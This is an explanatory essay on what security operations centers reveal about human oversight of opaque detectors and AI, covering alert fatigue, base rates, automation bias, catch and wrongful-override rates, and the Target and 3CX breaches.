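# What security operations centers show about human oversight of opaque AI

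## Security operations centers and what human oversight requires

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. An organization can run its own SOC or hire an outside firm. Programs called detectors flag activity that may be malicious, and human analysts then decide what each flag means, often without being able to see why the detector raised it.

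Lawmakers now want a similar arrangement for AI more widely. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems. For about two decades, SOC analysts have been checking the output of machines they cannot fully inspect, so their record is one of the few places to look for evidence on whether such oversight works.

### One alert, from detector to closure

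In *99% False Positives*, an interview study of SOC staff by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), a SOC manager described a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, and attackers try to insert such commands into websites. A detection rule matched the two words in network traffic, so every sale of the table triggered an attack alert. The team could not switch the rule off, because a real attack would match it too.

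The detector usually passes such an alert to a security information and event management system (SIEM). The SIEM collects alerts and logs from firewalls, servers and other machines, converts them to a common format, links related events and ranks the results. An analyst then opens the case. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a fourteen-month field study in the SOC of a large university, describes this first level of review, called tier 1 triage. The analyst reads the alert, gathers evidence from security tools and logs, decides whether the activity is harmless or needs escalation, and writes the result in a ticket. A playbook written by experienced colleagues usually sets out these steps.

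In the furniture shop case, an analyst who reads the traffic and knows what the customer sells can close the ticket. Practitioners call this alert a benign trigger because the rule matched its intended pattern, but the activity had a legitimate business explanation. If the traffic had contained a working database command, the case would have gone to tier 2, where analysts investigate incidents in depth. Tier 3 staff do forensic work and hunt for attacks that no detector flagged.

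### Detectors and opacity

The drop-table detector is a written rule, or signature. A person specifies a pattern, and the software raises an alert whenever something matches it. Anomaly detection software records a baseline of what is normal for a network or a user and flags departures from it. These departures often have innocent causes. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team had once been misled by a customer whose network went silent on Fridays because its working week was different. Engineers train a machine-learned classifier on examples of malicious and harmless files, or of program behavior, rather than writing a pattern by hand. The classifier then gives each new case a label or a score.

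Language-model agents, which use tools to carry out many steps with little human direction, are the most recent addition to security operations centers, and they tend to work on alerts that other systems have produced. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) separate upstream detection, which turns raw activity into alerts, from downstream screening, which filters, ranks and connects those alerts. The language models in their survey do downstream work, such as summarizing incidents and helping with investigations. An analyst who reviews such a model's output is checking one automated system's assessment of another's.

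For oversight purposes, a detector is opaque if the reviewer cannot see or reconstruct its reasons for a given verdict, whether it uses rules or a learned model. Interviewees in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues complained about black boxes while talking mostly about commercial signature tools. The vendor kept the logic secret and supplied a one-sentence description; as an incident responder put it, "you don't know what logic they put inside". The vendor's own engineers may understand the same tool fully. A small learned model that shows its few decision steps beside the alert would be more open to an analyst than a signature whose logic is hidden.

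On this definition, experience with closed rules counts as evidence about opaque AI, because the analyst is in much the same position with both. The comparison is limited because a vendor could publish a secret rule, while a large neural network may contain no compact reason for its output that anyone could publish.

### What a reviewer needs

Human oversight requires more than showing a person the verdict. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can reliably reduce risk only under four conditions: causal power (some available action would avert the harm), epistemic access (the person knows enough to see the risk and choose the action), self-control (the person can decide and follow through) and fitting intentions (the person wants to avert the harm). The paper reaches these conditions by philosophical argument, not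 measurement. SOC work shows what they mean in practice, and to apply them there it helps to divide them slightly differently, into time, independent evidence, competence, authority and a reason to care.

The most obvious requirement of human oversight is time. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that when a badly written signature constantly triggers alerts, "nobody's got the time to review all of them". Oversight also requires attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.

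Independent evidence is information, other than the verdict itself, that a reviewer can use to check the verdict. When an alert flags a DROP TABLE command, the analyst can read the traffic that triggered it. If the traffic is encrypted, there may be nothing readable to check the alert against, and outside firms see only the logs that a customer agrees to share. A reviewer who has just the detector's score can only accept it or guess whether it is right.

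Competence in a SOC requires both technical skill and knowledge of the particular customer, which general training in computer security does not provide. One team spent time investigating heavy outgoing traffic from a customer to another company before finding out that the customer had just bought that company.

Analysts' authority varies. At some outside firms, they can notify the customer but cannot cut a connection. That may be enough, as long as somebody acts on the notice. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organization ignores by default.

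The last requirement, a reason to care, depends heavily on what the employer rewards. Some SOCs judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, which favors quick dismissal. Outside firms can instead encourage analysts to raise alarms. An engineer at one such firm said most analysts were afraid not to raise an alarm with the customer. These incentives can lead even conscientious analysts towards opposite mistakes.

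Where these things are missing, review can do harm beyond the errors it lets through. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an illusion of control, in which an organization makes people responsible for preventing harm but doesn't give them the means to do it. The paper also distinguishes degrees of success. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails. Error detection is harder, because the person has to notice that an output is wrong. The hardest is what the paper calls synergy, where people correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, to the point where person and machine together do better than either would separately.

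### Catch rate and wrongful override rate

Testing for that last kind of success requires two numbers. There are four possible outcomes, because the machine's verdict is either right or wrong and the reviewer either keeps or reverses it.

| | Reviewer lets the verdict stand | Reviewer reverses the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine's verdict is wrong** | Missed error | Caught error |
| **Machine's verdict is right** | Correct verdict kept | Wrongful override |

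The catch rate is the share of the machine's wrong verdicts that the reviewer corrects (caught errors divided by the top row's total). The wrongful override rate is the share of the machine's correct verdicts that the reviewer reverses (wrongful overrides divided by the bottom row's total).

The catch rate and the wrongful override rate can each mislead when read alone, and so can accuracy. Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alerts and only 10 concern real attacks. (One lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives, meaning harmless cases labelled malicious, though most of these turned out to be benign triggers.) If each alert counts as a verdict of "malicious", 990 of the verdicts are wrong. An analyst who escalates everything scores 0% on both rates, and tier 2 receives all 1,000 cases. An analyst who closes everything scores 100% on both and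 is right 99% of the time, but misses all ten attacks. A more careful analyst closes 90% of the false alerts and, by mistake, one of the ten real ones. Only 900 of this analyst's 1,000 decisions are right, but they achieve the purpose of triage, because tier 2 now gets just 108 cases and these include nine of the ten attacks.

An analyst who reverses verdicts at random, however often, will on average have a catch rate equal to the wrongful override rate, because right and wrong verdicts are equally likely to be reversed. The two useless analysts, who always agree or always override, are the extreme cases. Review adds something only when the catch rate is higher than the wrongful override rate.

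How much higher depends on how often the machine errs. Write *e* for the share of its verdicts that are wrong, *c* for the catch rate and *w* for the wrongful override rate. Review removes a share *e* × *c* of errors and creates a share (1 − *e*) × *w* of new ones, so it lowers the total only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

If a triage agent is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors and reverses 4% of its correct verdicts removes 30 errors per 1,000 cases but adds 38. As the agent improves, it makes fewer errors to catch and more correct verdicts that a reviewer could wrongly reverse, so even a low rate of wrong reversals can do more harm than good. But this calculation counts all errors equally. If the 30 are missed intrusions and the 38 are needless investigations, many SOCs would gladly accept the trade.

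Both rates also cover only verdicts that reach a reviewer, so they leave out attacks that no detector flags, which produce no alert to review. Calculating the rates requires knowing the true answer in each case, which a working SOC may learn months later or never.

### Disuse and automation bias

Research on cockpits and control rooms had already named both ways of failing. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) reviewed studies of how people work with automated systems and called the neglect or underuse of automation "disuse". They found that false alarms commonly cause it. Designers often set the balance between false alarms and missed events without considering the base rate, which in a SOC is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that are malicious. If attacks are rare, a sensitive detector produces mostly false alarms, and people start to ignore them. In a SOC, disuse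 takes the form of wrongful overrides, in which someone dismisses a correct warning.

The opposite failure is overreliance, which Parasuraman and Riley called misuse. It leads people to monitor poorly or to let the machine's output skew their decisions. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues studied this as automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes omission errors, where people miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, from commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

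In one of the experiments, 80 students performed a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to. Half had an automated aid that was right about 94% of the time, and the experimenters told them that the aid was fallible but the gauges were always accurate. On six events the aid stayed silent, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these, against 0.2 for students without it. On six others the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or the map. Students followed an average of 3.9 of these instructions, so they caught only about a third of the errors, even though reliable evidence was on the same screen. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses against 84. An organization that looked only at the total would have correctly concluded that the aid helped, but would not have seen how rarely people checked it. The size of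 the effect may not carry over to SOC analysts, because the participants were students doing a few simulated flying tasks.

### How far the evidence reaches

SOCs are a useful case because their staff make judgments with real stakes every day, and few other workplaces have had so much practice at this. When attackers broke into the American retailer Target in 2013, a malware detector that the company had bought months earlier for $1.6 million raised an alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target's SOC in Bangalore picked up the alarm and escalated it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which did not act. Security staff had also switched off a function that could have deleted the malicious file automatically.

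Researchers have observed little of that practice directly. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, searched for work from 2005 to 2025 that mentioned SOCs, false positives, explanation and some form of user study. They found 257 documents, of which 74 were peer-reviewed papers. After adding one paper that the search had missed, they counted 55 with user studies. Of these, 34 drew their data from interviews and seven from field exercises. Only 14 stated that all their participants were SOC professionals. The search terms leaned towards explanation, so they will have missed some relevant research, but the proportions still suggest that direct observation is rare.

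Samples are small too, typically 10 to 20 people, largely because few companies want outsiders to watch how they handle attacks. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs, most of them in Britain, and the field experiment by Moosmann and colleagues had 12 analysts from one SOC. A bigger problem is that interviews record what people believe about their work. They can show that analysts distrust a tool and why, but they cannot measure a catch rate. Their findings can also conflict. A 2019 interview study by Kokulu and colleagues reported that SOC staff did not consider false positives a significant issue, whereas 14 of the 20 people Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed said their tools produced them frequently. The studies may disagree partly because only some analysts count benign triggers as false positives.

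Much of this evidence concerns tools that follow written rules. Only two of those 20 respondents used tools based on machine learning. The SOC that Moosmann and colleagues studied in April 2025 used its standard rule set and had no AI system in operation. There are many studies of AI for SOCs, but most test software on public datasets or in simulations. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small subset drew on production systems or field work.

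Studies of language models in SOCs have begun to appear, with the same limits. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners in which over-reliance was a central concern, but the interviews did not measure it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* studies the work more directly, because its researchers built an AI companion and watched analysts use it on live tickets. However, the study took place at a single university, where most of the analysts were students.

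## How many alerts reviewers can check

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates how heavily false alarms outnumber real ones when attacks are rare, even if the detector is accurate. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, a formula for how likely something is given a piece of evidence.

### The base-rate calculation

Axelsson begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. If the disease affects 1 in 10,000 people, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, a result Axelsson admits finding surprising.

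Suppose 1 event in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 99% of malicious events and 1% of harmless ones. A million events then include 100 malicious ones, of which the detector flags 99, and 999,900 harmless ones, of which it flags 9,999. The analysts receive 10,098 alerts, and only 99 of them, about 1%, are for malicious events.

More generally, write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate (the share of malicious events that the detector flags) and *f* for the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless events that it flags). The share of alerts that are real is

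*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

When attacks are rare, the share of alerts that are real depends far more on the false-positive rate *f* than on the detection rate *d*. In the example, perfect detection would still leave only 1% of alerts real, whereas cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 9%. For half of the alerts to be real, *f* has to be about as low as the base rate.

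People use "false positive rate" to mean both *f* and the share of alerts that are false. In the example, *f* is 1% and the share of false alerts is 99%, so a vendor could report 1% and an analyst 99% for the same product, and both would be right.

Axelsson then applied the rule to an imaginary site with a few dozen users, one security officer and a million log entries a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten entries, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, *f* must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. Grouping the entries in tens gives 100,000 events a day, and if *f* is 1 in 1,000, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day along with the two real ones. Axelsson expected that at that rate nobody would care when the alarm went off. He extrapolated this from research on power stations, paper mills and ships, because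 nobody had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection.

### Four years of alerts at one SOC

Axelsson had to assume a base rate, but *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the alert log of a real SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois with more than 17,000 users. One network monitoring tool there raised about 115.6 million alerts between April 2018 and July 2022. The tool averaged about 135,000 alerts a day until August 2020, partly because of heavy scanning by a botnet in 2018. From December 2020, when the SOC had better rules, it averaged about 25,000 a day.

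For this later period, the researchers worked out as far as they could why the alerts had fired.

| Reason for the alert | Number of alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

An attack counts as successful here if the attacker got into a system or did damage. The three known successful attacks in the period produced 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts in the log. One attack produced 1,101 of these, and the other two produced 13 in total.

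Even an attack that sets off many alerts can continue for hours before anyone stops it. At 03:42 one night in November 2021, an attacker got into a database server through an account that had no password. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning other machines. An analyst recognized the attack and cut the server off at 07:11. By then it had set off 1,100 alerts, while the average machine on the network produced 0.14 in four hours. The SOC operates around the clock, with fewer people at night. Across its records since 2002, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning.

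The team had nine members. If all nine had done nothing but review these alerts for eight hours every day, each would have had about 15,000 to check per day in the earlier period, or roughly two seconds per alert, and about 2,800 in the later period, or roughly ten seconds per alert.

This calculation illustrates the analysts' workload rather than how they actually worked. From December 2020, an automatic blocker handled 45% of the alerts, leaving the analysts about 13,800 a day, or 19 seconds for each. Analysts can also dismiss many similar alerts together. But nobody works every day, and the log leaves out alerts from the SOC's other tools. They also had to investigate successful attacks, which took 53 days on average. Even on generous assumptions, they could not have gathered evidence on every alert, so rules and software had to largely determine which ones they examined.

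Reducing the number of alerts can also remove evidence. When an attacker scanned 200 machines, the monitoring tool combined the results into one alert and left out the list of targets. Only about half of the 14.4 million alerts identified a victim. Yang and colleagues recovered many of the missing targets from the network's connection logs, but the SOC deletes those logs after two years because they take up so much space.

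### Alerts that nobody investigates

Figures for the industry as a whole are less reliable. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, published *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) in March 2026. According to the paper, nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organizations, and two thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace. Fuchs credits the two-thirds figure to the institute's 2025 survey, but neither number appears in the published report of that survey, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025). A company called TandemTrace sponsored the 2026 paper, which the SANS Institute describes as a case for combining analysts with AI.

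The paper's workload calculation is easier to check. An organization that receives 4,500 alerts a day and spends ten minutes on each needs 750 hours of work a day, or 94 analysts working eight-hour shifts without a break. Few SOCs are nearly that large. In Crowley's 2025 survey, the most common size was two to ten people, and 79% of SOCs ran around the clock. A team of ten working 40 hours a week each can keep only two or three people on duty at any time, before holidays and sick leave.

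*Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports on a survey of 250 security professionals by Prophet Security, a vendor. Respondents said they left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated for lack of time or staff, and 60% said that an uninvestigated alert had later turned into a material incident. These figures are respondents' own estimates, collected by a company with an interest in the subject. I would trust them as a sign that uninvestigated alerts are common, but not to within ten percentage points.

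SANS's most recent survey, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), collected 444 responses from people working in monitoring or security operations and another 69 from executives. Among respondents, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. The rest mostly used them individually, without consistent checks on the output. AI may shorten the queue of alerts, but someone then needs time to check its summaries and verdicts too.

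The usual performance figures would not show whether anyone checks the alerts. For ten years running, SOCs in the survey have reported the number of incidents handled more often than any other metric, and 70% of respondents named it in 2026. Crowley points out that this number measures how busy a SOC is, not whether it caught the right threats.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

Nearly half of the alerts in Illinois were benign triggers, which a more accurate detector would not have removed. About 2.7 million came from outside firms that the center had allowed to test its defenses. Another 2.6 million reported that logging had failed, and 1.4 million arose mostly because the center hosted websites for partner organizations on its own network. Yang and colleagues had to go through each category of alert with two of the center's analysts to identify these.

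Even people inside the SOC did not always know which activity was legitimate. The most persistent "attacker" in the log, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the automatic blocker and never documented.

Benign triggers also made up most of the 99% false positives that a lead analyst reported to Alahmadi and colleagues, so that figure does not measure how often the technology was wrong. An interviewee at another SOC gave the example of a rule that flags outdated versions of Java. The rule is always correct, but it keeps producing alerts because many companies run old versions for years.

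Their survey of 20 practitioners fits this reading. Twelve agreed that most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts, and four disagreed. Respondents were almost evenly split, however, on whether those systems are inadequate at detecting attacks, with six agreeing and seven disagreeing. The share of alerts that were real threats varied widely. One respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another found 50 in every 200. The researchers recruited this small sample through senior managers they could reach, so the survey cannot show which rate is typical.

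For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed 18 analysts and managers from six industries. Fifteen said false positives were not a major issue. The most common complaint was that SOCs could not see enough of the networks they were supposed to protect.

Part of the explanation may be that these SOCs had already tuned their detectors. All the participants corrected false positives by hand as they found them, and one manager described a "pretty good cycle" for doing so. Another warned that a SOC could eliminate every false positive, but only by missing some real attacks. A manageable queue can therefore mean that a SOC's rules are good or that they now miss attacks, and the analysts who work through the queue cannot easily tell which.

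The share of alerts that are false positives also depends on how the term is defined. In the Illinois log, 99.99% of alerts had no known link to a successful attack, but at least 76% had correctly matched either hostile activity or a condition that the rules were meant to report. A practitioner could therefore reasonably call false positives overwhelming or a minor problem.

### How rare targets affect reviewers

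More time would not solve everything, because people get worse at finding things that seldom appear. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People also get worse at detecting things during a long watch (the vigilance decrement).

*Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) tested the effects of update speed and match frequency in a simulated security task. For 40 minutes, 24 volunteers watched a scrolling list of internet addresses and port numbers and pressed a key whenever a new entry matched one already on the screen. The list updated every 7.5 seconds for half of them and every 3.75 seconds for the others. Matches appeared in either 20% or 5% of updates.

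The volunteers detected 83% of matches when matches were common and 72% when they were rare. Speed made a bigger difference, with 89% detected at the slow pace and 66% at the fast one. Rarity seemed to reduce detection mainly at the fast pace, where volunteers detected 77% of matches when they were common and 56% when they were rare. At the slow pace, they detected about 89% in both cases. This interaction between rarity and speed narrowly missed statistical significance, and each combination had only six people. Average detection stayed at about 80% for half an hour, then fell to 69% in the last ten minutes.

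The researchers acknowledge that software could easily do this matching. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) used a task closer to ordinary work, a simulated office job in which participants handled 300 emails. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and they were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group. Sawyer and Hancock conclude that as automated filters remove more attacks, people become more likely to miss the ones that remain, which they call the prevalence paradox. An attacker could exploit this by keeping attacks rare.

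Research on airport baggage screening suggests why people miss rare targets. Studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that when only about 2% of X-ray images contain a target, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. They find fewer targets but also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they have become less willing to report a target. Experience does not necessarily prevent this. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, security professionals also failed to detect fake IDs when these were rare, and the experiments did not support using feedback as a remedy.

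In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 52 volunteers at a university, many of them students, judged alerts about suspicious logins, such as a user logging in from Seattle and then from Moscow less than two hours later. False alerts made up 50% of the total for one group and 86% for the other. The median participant in each group escalated about 85% of the real alerts, with no significant difference between the groups.

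The median participant's escalations were correct 80% of the time in the group with fewer false alerts and 33% of the time in the group with more. One participant in the second group recalled escalating many doubtful cases so that no threat would go unnoticed. In a working SOC, this would protect against missed attacks but give tier 2 more work.

This result does not rule out a prevalence effect in SOCs. Each participant in the second group saw only seven real alerts, too few for a precise estimate. The group's average detection rate was lower (69% against 78%), although the medians were close. Real alerts made up 14% of the group's alerts, far more than in the Illinois log, and the experimenters suggest that detection may fall only when real attacks are much rarer.

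Participants in the experiment spent an average of 16 seconds per alert in the first group and 21 in the second, although each alert had only a few fields and they had a guide to interpreting them. In the illustrative calculation for Illinois, reviewers had 19 seconds per alert after automatic blocking, and those alerts could require searching several logs.

### Attacks that raise no alert

Between 2018 and 2022, the Illinois SOC recorded 11 successful attacks, and network alerts revealed at most seven of them. In the other four, attackers used compromised accounts to steal credentials or data, send phishing emails or mine cryptocurrency. The SOC learned of two of these because users noticed something wrong, and of the other two through other channels, such as a mailing list for network administrators.

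If a detector flags seven of 11 attacks, even perfect reviewers of its alerts will catch only 64% of the attacks. Reviewers who recognize nine out of ten real alerts will catch 57%. Eleven attacks are too few to give a reliable rate, and the SOC's other tools may have been able to detect some of the four that the detector missed. But the count leaves out any attack that nobody discovered, and the researchers note that the unexplained alerts could include some of these.

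A high probability that unflagged events are harmless can obscure this blind spot, because it doesn't measure how many attacks the detector misses. At Axelsson's base rate, Bayes' rule gives a probability of at least 99.998%, and Axelsson saw no cause for concern in that figure. But a detector that never flagged anything would also reach 99.998%, because almost all events are harmless.

Reviewers need evidence from outside the alert queue to find activity the detector missed. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 77% of respondents said user reports trigger a response from their SOC, compared with 78% for automated SIEM alerts and 63% for evidence found while hunting for threats. Such discoveries can also improve the detector. After missing the cryptocurrency mining, the Illinois SOC wrote new rules to detect it, and when someone later used an internal account to mine Bitcoin, a single alert exposed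 them.

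## When analysts dismiss correct warnings

Even careful analysts can stop relying on a detector and dismiss its correct warnings. Each step can be a sensible response to many false alarms that come with little explanation.

### Why checking stops being worthwhile

Whether it pays to investigate an alert depends on the chance that the alert is real (*p*), the chance that an investigation would reveal this (*q*), the loss the organization would then avoid (*L*) and the cost of investigating (*C*). It pays if

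*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

Frequent false alarms lower *p*. Suppose an investigation costs $10 of an analyst's time and always reveals the truth, and a missed intrusion costs $1 million. If one alert in 100 is real, investigating is worth $10,000 per alert on average. If one in 10,000 is real, it is worth $100, still ten times its cost. By this arithmetic analysts should investigate nearly every alert, but their hours are fixed, and many SOCs receive more alerts than their staff can check. Opening one alert therefore means leaving another unopened, so analysts put alerts from a detector with a poor record at the back of the queue.

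The analyst could still pick out the real alert if it looked different from the others. When 1% of alerts are real, the odds that any one alert is real are 1 to 99. A detail that appears ten times as often in real alerts as in false ones raises the odds to 10 to 99, or about 9%, and one that appears a hundred times as often raises them to about even. If the alert shows only a label that all of this detector's alerts carry, the chance stays at 1%. An alert without reasons also lowers *q*, because the analyst doesn't know where to look, and raises *C*, because investigating takes longer.

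The analyst then assumes from experience that the alert is a false alarm. That assumption is right 99 times out of 100, but the one real threat looks like the rest when the analyst closes the alert. Until someone discovers the mistake, the alert is counted as a false positive, which can make the detector seem less accurate than it is.

### Why practitioners reject tools

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use, manage, build or study tools that classify activity as malicious or harmless. Participants said they would discard a tool that raised too many false positives. One manager expected annoyed customers to "immediately throw it out". Participants were more tolerant of false negatives, the attacks that a tool misses, reasoning that all tools miss some attacks and another tool may catch them.

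This disuse happens when organizations choose which product to buy. Buyers see false positives every day but may never hear about the attacks a product missed, so vendors have good reason to make their products raise fewer alerts. A researcher in the study said that with machine learning, keeping the false-positive rate very low sometimes means losing many real detections.

Most participants also found machine-learning tools hard to use, partly because the tools gave no reason for a particular verdict. The manager who had talked about annoyed customers said, "ML for most people is like a check engine light". A driver who sees the light knows that something is wrong but has to spend time finding out what. Participants generally found written rules easier, since an analyst can trace an alert back to the rule that produced it. But rule sets become complicated, and the person reading an alert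 often didn't write the rule. The same manager described analysts rushing to find a rule's author to ask what the rule meant. Another participant tested rules and learned models in much the same way, by running them on historical data.

Several participants did not want machine learning to work alone, especially where it would respond automatically. "I want a human to be the final button pusher", one manager said. Requiring human approval protects a business from a detector that blocks the wrong thing, but if a person dismisses a correct warning, no automatic response follows.

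The researchers asked whether four kinds of explanation would help: the features that most influenced the verdict, a confidence score, similar past cases, and the history of the file or machine in question. Between 14 and 16 of the 18 participants expected each kind to be useful, while two thought none of them would be enough. Ten wanted explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted help understanding the event itself. Nobody said confidence scores would help them understand the event. Participants wanted to know who was attacking and why, whether it had happened before, and which addresses or ports to block.

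One engineer also worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to close a real alert as a false positive. Another wanted each alert to show how colleagues had ranked similar ones, and would follow their ranking if 50 experienced analysts had given those alerts low priority. This would save time when the 50 were right, but it could also spread their mistakes to analysts who joined later. These are all expectations, and only experiments can show whether explanations improve decisions.

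Only two of the 18 participants were security analysts, while seven were managers, so the study is better evidence of why organizations reject tools than of how analysts respond to a particular alert.

### Distrust before the first false alarm

In *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, Oesch and colleagues (2020) studied six analysts from US Navy SOCs who used two machine-learning tools on a test network that simulated real users and traffic. The analysts had no clear idea of how the tools arrived at their scores, and the researchers concluded that this led to mistrust, misuse or both. Someone who doesn't know what a high score means can ignore it or rely on it too much.

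The study found no correlation between the analysts' performance and their education or years of experience. It included only six analysts, too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship, so experience may still matter.

People may also resist a machine's advice before it has given them any false alarms. Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, gave 57 master's students eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center. The experimenters varied whether the final recommendation appeared to come from a human expert or an AI algorithm. Students tended to disagree with the recommendation when it appeared to come from the algorithm, a pattern psychologists call algorithm aversion. Knowledge of machine learning made no difference. Students with more security expertise tended to agree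 with the recommendations.

The students did not, however, see the AI's advice as more biased. The researchers used an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference between two groups is too small to matter, and found that perceived bias was equivalent for the two labels. Students who disagreed with a recommendation did rate its bias differently, whichever label it carried. A SOC that only asked its analysts whether a tool is biased might therefore miss a tendency to reject its advice.

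The experiment does not show how often students wrongly overrode recommendations, because a student who disagreed with one may have been right. The students also assessed written reports at their own desks, rather than working through a queue of alerts. Van Gerwen and colleagues say experiments with experienced professionals are still needed.

### Target, 2013

A detector from the company FireEye raised the alarm at the retailer Target. The following dates come from *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report that relies on press coverage and analyses by security firms.

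| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| November 12 | Attackers enter Target's network |
| November 15–28 | They put card-stealing malware on a small number of checkout terminals |
| About November 28 | Target's Symantec antivirus software detects malicious behavior involving a server |
| November 30 | The malware is now on most terminals. Attackers install a program on the same server to move the stolen data out, and the FireEye detector raises alerts |
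| December 2–3 | Attackers update the program twice, setting off more alerts, and card data starts to leave the network |
| December 12 | The US Department of Justice contacts Target |
| December 15 | Target has removed most of the malware |
| December 19 | Target announces the theft of 40 million card records |

Riley, Elgin and colleagues (2014) reported in *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers*, for Bloomberg Businessweek, that staff in Bangalore escalated the warning to Minneapolis on November 30. They had spoken to more than ten former employees and eight other people with knowledge of the attack. By the Senate report's dates, staff in Minneapolis had about two days to act before any card data left the network.

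Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, quotes the magazine's judgment that the alarms should have been "impossible to miss". Two outside experts who had worked with FireEye products disagreed. They told Reuters, in a story carried by NDTV as *Target declined to act on early alerts of cyber breach*, that the alert had only the generic name "malware.binary". They said that security staff rarely get excited about alerts with so little information, and guessed that Target received hundreds of them a day. A former employee told the Star Tribune that the SOC saw between 10,000 and 50,000 alerts a day from all sources. If that was also true in late 2013, at least 130,000 alerts arrived between November 30 and December 12. The attackers installed or updated their program five times in that period, and the detector reportedly raised an alert each time.

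But the FireEye detector was only partly opaque. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's staff, it rated the alerts as urgent and identified the servers where the attackers planned to send the data. Symantec's software had flagged the same server two days earlier. Anyone who had opened the case and put these facts together would have had good reason to investigate, though the generic name may have made that less likely.

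The public evidence doesn't settle whether anyone in Minneapolis examined the alert. Target's spokeswoman said that the team had evaluated the activity, acted on it and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up", which would mean that people looked at the evidence and judged it wrongly. Target was facing lawsuits when it made that statement. The outside experts, who had no inside knowledge, suggested instead that staff had too many alerts to respond to them all. More staff might solve that problem, but would not necessarily correct a bad judgment. The Senate staff wrote only that Target's team could have taken the alert for a false positive if the system often raised alarms. One consultant told the Star Tribune that the team probably did not trust the detector yet, because it was still new and needed adjustment.

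MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014) quotes the head of security at another FireEye customer, who said that switching off automatic deletion, as Target had done, was not unusual because security teams want to make the final decision themselves. He warned that this also puts pressure on them to find infected computers quickly. The two experts in the Reuters story said that the vast majority of customers disabled automatic deletion because it sometimes mistook harmless data for malware and could halt email and web traffic. One of them worked for Cylance, another security vendor, so he had some interest in pointing out a weakness of FireEye's product.

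Earlier false alarms may therefore have contributed to the breach by making staff slow to investigate and by giving them a reason to turn off automatic deletion. With automatic deletion off, the malware would stay in place unless somebody acted.

### 3CX, 2023

The 3CX case offers more direct evidence of why people dismissed a warning, because the company's chief executive gave reporters his reasons. More than 600,000 organizations use 3CX's software for telephone and video calls over the internet. Zetter's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks* describes how hackers working for North Korea reached the servers on which 3CX built its desktop app and inserted a backdoor. Customers then received the malicious code in an ordinary update with 3CX's digital signature.

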